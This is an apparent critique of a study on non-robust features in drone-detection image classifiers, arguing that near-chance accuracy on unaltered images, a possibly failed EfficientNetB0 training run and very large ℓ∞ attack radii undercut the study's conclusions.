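At ℓ∞ radii of 0.25 and 0.5, the second classifiers built on MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 had average precisions of 0.996 and 0.998 on attacked test images. The one built on EfficientNetB0 scored 0.496, about the same as guessing (0.5). The study concludes that the first two networks have useful non-robust features and that EfficientNetB0 does not. It finds no link between having these features and a network's size or robustness.

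On the original test images, however, all three second classifiers were close to guessing at radius 0.5. They scored between 0.034 and 0.039, and guessing would score 0.035. In 2019 the evidence for useful features was accuracy on unaltered images, and none of the three networks meets that standard. An attack can leave a recognisable trace of the target label in every image, and a new classifier can learn that trace perfectly even if nothing like it occurs in natural photographs.

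The EfficientNetB0 result may simply reflect failed training. At radius 0.5, the model's scores on the original images equal the guessing baseline for every kind of non-drone and don't vary between runs. A classifier that gives every image the same score would produce exactly these figures.

The radii are also very large. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 is about eight times the usual 8/255, and at 0.5 no feature can be robust if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The researchers chose such radii because the classifiers resisted weaker attacks fairly well. At 4/255, all three networks did better than chance on attacked images, and the researchers describe their features as relatively robust at that radius.
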